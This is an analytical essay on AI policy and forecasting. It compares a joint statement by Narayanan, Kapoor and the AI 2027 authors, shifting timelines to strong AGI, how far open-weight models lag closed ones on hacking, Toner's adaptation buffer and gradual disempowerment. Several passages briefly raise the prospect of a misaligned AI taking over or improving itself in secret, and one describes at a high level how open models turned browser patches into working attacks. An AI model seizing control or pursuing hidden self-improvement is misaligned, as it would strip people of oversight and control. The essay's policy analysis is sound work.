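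All the signatories agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives. Until then, people can move to other tasks when AI takes over theirs, and the tasks that remain unautomated limit the whole process. Strong AGI would remove that limit because it would be at least as good as people at moving to new tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view would have failed or stopped being useful if companies built and deployed strong AGI within ten years. They don't expect this, because they think developers can't build strong AGI in a laboratory and would need slow feedback from real use.

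The statement makes six points about policy.

| Subject | What the signatories agree on | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | It is unsolved. Fund research, but treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and have other defences | The *AI 2027* authors expect those other defences to fail against superhuman AI |
| Critical systems | Current AI shouldn't have autonomous control of data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies or government decisions | The *AI 2027* authors might later hand important decisions to AI that people have rigorously shown to be safe |
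| Transparency | Require developers to disclose safety measures, have independent auditors test models during and after training, and protect whistleblowers and outside researchers | No stated difference |
| Government | Build the expertise to track AI's abilities and spread, and coordinate defences outside AI companies | No stated difference |
| Diffusion | It is generally good, because it brings benefits and helps defenders learn, though nobody should force AI into everything | No stated difference |
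| Secret self-improvement | Rapid progress in secret would be dangerous, so governments should watch for it | Whether automated research would cause an explosion of progress or run into outside limits |

This agreement is impressive because the signatories expect such different futures, but none of them represents people who fear gradual disempowerment. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen mainly fear that a misaligned AI will take over. If developers could prove that an AI was aligned, they might let it make important decisions. Kulveit and colleagues would still worry, because they think people can lose their influence to AIs that do what their owners want. They would also be uneasy about the point on diffusion, because an agency that adopts AI for good reasons may stop needing its caseworkers.

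### A year later

The signatories expected the world in early 2029 to look basically as it did in 2025, with people doing most jobs and AI unable to "independently discover new science". They thought AI might still fail at simple errands, such as booking a flight to Paris, at the end of 2029.

People still do most jobs, but AI has since solved major open problems in mathematics, more than two years before the date in the statement. It would be a weak defence of the forecast to say that mathematics isn't science, or that people chose the problems, because few people in 2025 would have expected a technology that couldn't make discoveries to solve such problems.

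Unlike most research, mathematics produces answers that a computer can check. Newsroom America reports that companies have used reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, to make AI much better at mathematics and coding. Reinforcement learning is harder to use when success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. In METR's tests, models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So the signatories correctly expected AI's abilities to be uneven, even though they misjudged how soon it would make discoveries.

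### Moving forecasts

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, have changed their forecasts several times. In April 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2028, and Lifland's and Larsen's were both 2031. By the time of the joint statement, Kokotajlo's had slipped to 2030, Lifland's to 2035 and Larsen's to 2033. In 2026 the forecasts started to get shorter again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human programmers. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only slight changes.

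Three months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved the forecast much earlier. It says that a "superhuman AI researcher", an AI that a company would rather have than the world's best human researchers, will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. In August even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. The update also gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028. That ability is close to the joint statement's definition of strong AGI, so the period in which all the signatories consider AI normal could end in about a year. Buterin's critics gave him roughly the same schedule.

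The biggest influence on the new forecast was METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making progress at about twice its historical rate and that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (roughly 2 to the power of 0.8). Under their most aggressive model in August, the chance of such a speedup by November was below 4 per cent. But METR wouldn't have been surprised if the overall rate was only 1.3 times the historical one. By the same calculation, AI's contribution would then be about 1.2.

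Lifland and colleagues used several methods to forecast when the superhuman researcher would arrive, with central dates ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028. That range understates the uncertainty because many of the methods rely on recent evidence from the same company, including its staff's estimates of how much AI helps them. The forecasters published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors. Still, a government that had planned around their 2035 date would have found its schedule badly out of date a year later. It would be wiser to begin with measures that already help in 2027 and add slower ones alongside them.

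### Capability is not diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that forecasting what AI can do is different from forecasting how it will affect society. In their 2025 guide, they thought this distinction would hold even if AI learned to improve itself. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. But the joint statement quotes them admitting that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this would be more likely if AI learned to improve itself.

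The economic evidence still mostly supports them. The US Census Bureau's business survey found that about 9 per cent of firms were using AI to produce goods or services in mid-2025, up from less than 4 per cent in autumn 2023. Adoption grew fast from a low level, and the survey counts a firm as a user even if it uses AI for one small task. In 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson found that American GDP was growing at an average rate, unemployment was below 5 per cent, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had looked vulnerable. National statistics lag behind changes in the economy, though, so they can't rule out a rapid shift that began in the autumn.

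Thompson accepted the argument about jobs but was much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Kapoor and Narayanan answered him in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which separates two arguments that readers had often confused. They expect AI to affect jobs slowly because organisations adopt it slowly. Their argument about misuse depends on the offence-defence balance and on how much resilience a society builds, because attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI.

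Slow diffusion gives an accountant time to retrain, but it doesn't protect a hospital from a criminal. The hospital's time to prepare depends on how soon the criminal can get the new capability.

### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, calls that delay an *adaptation buffer*. It begins when people can clearly see that AI will have some dangerous ability and ends when that ability is widely available. Defenders can use this time to prepare.

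Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the most advanced models from policies aimed at one fixed ability. The most advanced models keep getting more expensive to train, so inspectors can focus on a few huge data centres. Keeping a fixed ability away from terrorists runs into the problem Narayanan and Kapoor raised, because building a model with that ability gets cheaper every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up investigating anyone with a large garden, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

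She would lengthen the buffer at both ends. Better forecasts and tests, such as trials of whether a model helps novices make a biological weapon, let defenders start earlier. Limited restrictions, such as a delay before companies release open versions of new models, keep attackers from catching up as soon. Governments could use the time to help power companies rework their security, plan for recovery after a large attack, screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment.

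This narrows the dispute over nonproliferation. Kapoor and Narayanan oppose a permanent regime but accept that testing before release, "done well", could give defenders more time, as Project Glasswing tried to do. Toner doesn't promise that the buffer will be long enough, and she is pessimistic about how society would cope if several new threats arrived within a few years. A new technique could also make already downloaded models much better at hacking, leaving no buffer. Toner excludes AI takeover from her argument because people have no experience of adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

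### Six and a half months

For cyberattacks, the time open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones roughly indicates how long society has to prepare. Alexander Barry of Epoch AI found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well as the best closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier.

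Suppose a closed model shows a new ability to find flaws on 1 January, and that day it finds a serious one in software that hospitals use. If the lag is at the middle of Barry's range, anyone can download an equally capable model about 198 days later, in mid-July. The software maker takes 90 days to write, test and publish a fix, which leaves the hospitals 108 days to install it.

Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches found that organisations took about 55 days after a fix was available to repair half of the serious flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. About a fifth of the flaws were still open after six months and 8 per cent after a year. At those rates, between a fifth and a half of the vulnerable systems would still have the flaw when the open model arrived. If the maker had published the fix in 30 days, hospitals would have had 168 days to install it, and the share still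 exposed would have been closer to a fifth.

Fixing a flaw can also help attackers, because developers of open-source software often publish the corrected code before users receive the update. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) report in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 turned such corrections to the Firefox browser into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The victim only had to click once. An attacker could therefore be ready before even the most careful hospital had an update to install. Extra months before open models catch up won't solve this problem, because an open model can already carry out these attacks. Browser makers could help more by shortening the delay between publishing a correction and sending it to users.

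Other measurements of the gap differ, partly because they cover different abilities. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimated that two recent open models were 4 to 7 months behind on hacking, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found that an open model released in June matched the hacking ability of a closed one from February. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) suggests that the gap has broadly held since July. Kimi's weights came out five months after Mythos 5, and it performed comparably even though its developer had removed material on cyberattacks from its training.

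The general gap between open and closed models may be shorter. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates that on 3 December the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the closed models available to the public. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out a month earlier. That figure is more useful to defenders, because attackers could download the model from then on. But companies may have had equally good closed models for some time before releasing them. If they warn defenders about what those models can do, they lengthen the buffer without restricting anybody's access.

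### Preparing for a moving target

The most capable models keep improving while defenders prepare. Kinniment and colleagues found that the length of tasks AI agents can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow about 3.5 times in 6.5 months (2^(6.5/3.6)). If the closed model in January could complete tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, its successor in July could complete 28-hour tasks.

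A defence that takes longer to build than the buffer lasts will therefore face more capable attackers than its designers had in mind. If it takes *t* months to build and open models trail by *g* months, then

open-model task length on completion ÷ task length planned for = 2^((*t* − *g*)/3.6)

| Time to build the defence | Open models 4 months behind | 6.5 months behind | 12 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
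| 3 months | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 6.5 months | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 12 months | 4.7 | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| 24 months | 47 | 29 | 10 |

With a gap of 6.5 months, a three-month project is finished when open models can handle tasks only half as long as those it was designed for. By the time a two-year project is finished, open models can handle tasks 29 times as long as those it was designed for. The two-year project would still be far behind with a 12-month gap, which would probably require much stricter controls on open models.

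These ratios measure the length of tasks, not the harm an attacker could do, and nobody knows whether METR's trend will last for two years. But the table helps in choosing between defences. If a defence has to match the attacker's skill, defenders need to update it every few months. A proof that a program has no memory errors, a circuit breaker that someone can close by hand, and a caseworker who can pay claims from paper files all depend much less on the attacker's skill. Defences like these are the safest choices for slow projects because they are less likely to be obsolete when finished.

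### Whether societies are getting slower

So far only the models have changed in these calculations, but institutions can also get faster or slower. In *The Destabilising Effect of Technology*, Gabe and Shimi (2026) argue that societies have become worse at absorbing technological shocks. They think people find destructive uses of a new technology before constructive ones, because breaking things is easier than building them. Laws, treaties and cultural norms then bring the harm under control. For instance, nuclear weapons came before nuclear power stations, but no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. They say this process now works less well because technology develops faster and the institutions that used to absorb the shocks have weakened and become rigid.

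A backlog can build up even if institutions don't slow down. Suppose a regulator needs 18 months to deal with each new technology. If one arrives every two years, the regulator finishes with each one before the next arrives. If one arrives every year, after nine years it will have dealt with only six of the nine. If the regulator also slows down, it will fall behind sooner.

The evidence that technology has sped up is stronger than the evidence that institutions have weakened. Scientists and regulators produced Covid vaccines in under a year, though, which earlier generations could not have done. Gabe and Shimi expect human extinction by default if AI development continues as it has, but their account of how societies absorb shocks falls far short of establishing that. Kapoor and Narayanan don't share that fear, but they also think too much procedure has slowed American government. One official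 can restrict an AI company with an emergency order, while building resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies. Kapoor and Narayanan said they had not yet seen concrete federal action even on transparency, auditing and protection for researchers, which both sides of the joint statement support.

They also describe how societies adapted to the internet without restricting access to it. Teenagers could once bring down leading shopping sites and search engines, until better software, automated tests and rewards for reporting flaws made this harder. The transition was painful and took years. If open models trail by half a year and the next big improvement arrives before society has absorbed the last one, the same methods may work less well.

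### Slow harm

Some of Gabe and Shimi's best examples of a failure to adapt involve slow changes. Obesity rose over decades as companies sold more engineered food, and social media took years to change how people spend their attention. Societies had plenty of time to respond to both but didn't use it very well, so slow change doesn't guarantee that they will adapt.

One reason may be what the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly called "shifting baseline syndrome" in 1995. He noticed that each generation of fisheries scientists treated the stocks at the start of their own careers as normal, so a large decline could look modest to everyone who measured it. Suppose the share of decisions reviewed by caseworkers at the welfare agency falls from 90 per cent to 10 per cent over 20 years. A minister who serves for four years sees a fall of 16 points and can reasonably call it a gradual improvement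 in efficiency. If the same fall takes two years, the minister sees all of it. So do the hundreds of caseworkers who lose their jobs together and may strike. Over 20 years, most of them would retire instead.

But slow change is easier to reverse. Ten years into the decline, the agency would still have experienced staff who could train others, and the public would still have some leverage to demand this training. This supports Davidson's view that a gradual process gives people time to respond, provided they notice it. Reporting each year's figure beside the figure from a fixed starting year, such as 2026, would make the decline much harder to miss and cost almost nothing.

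The adaptation buffer doesn't help much against drift. If open models take a year to catch up, a hospital has more time to prepare for criminals who use them, but the welfare agency can already replace its caseworkers with a closed model from its supplier. The time available to deal with drift depends on how quickly organisations adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor find it reassuring that adoption is slow, and Kulveit and colleagues have reason to value that too, but Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to help diffusion along. If they succeed, or if AI that outperforms top experts makes waiting too expensive, the agency's 20-year decline could happen within a single minister's term.
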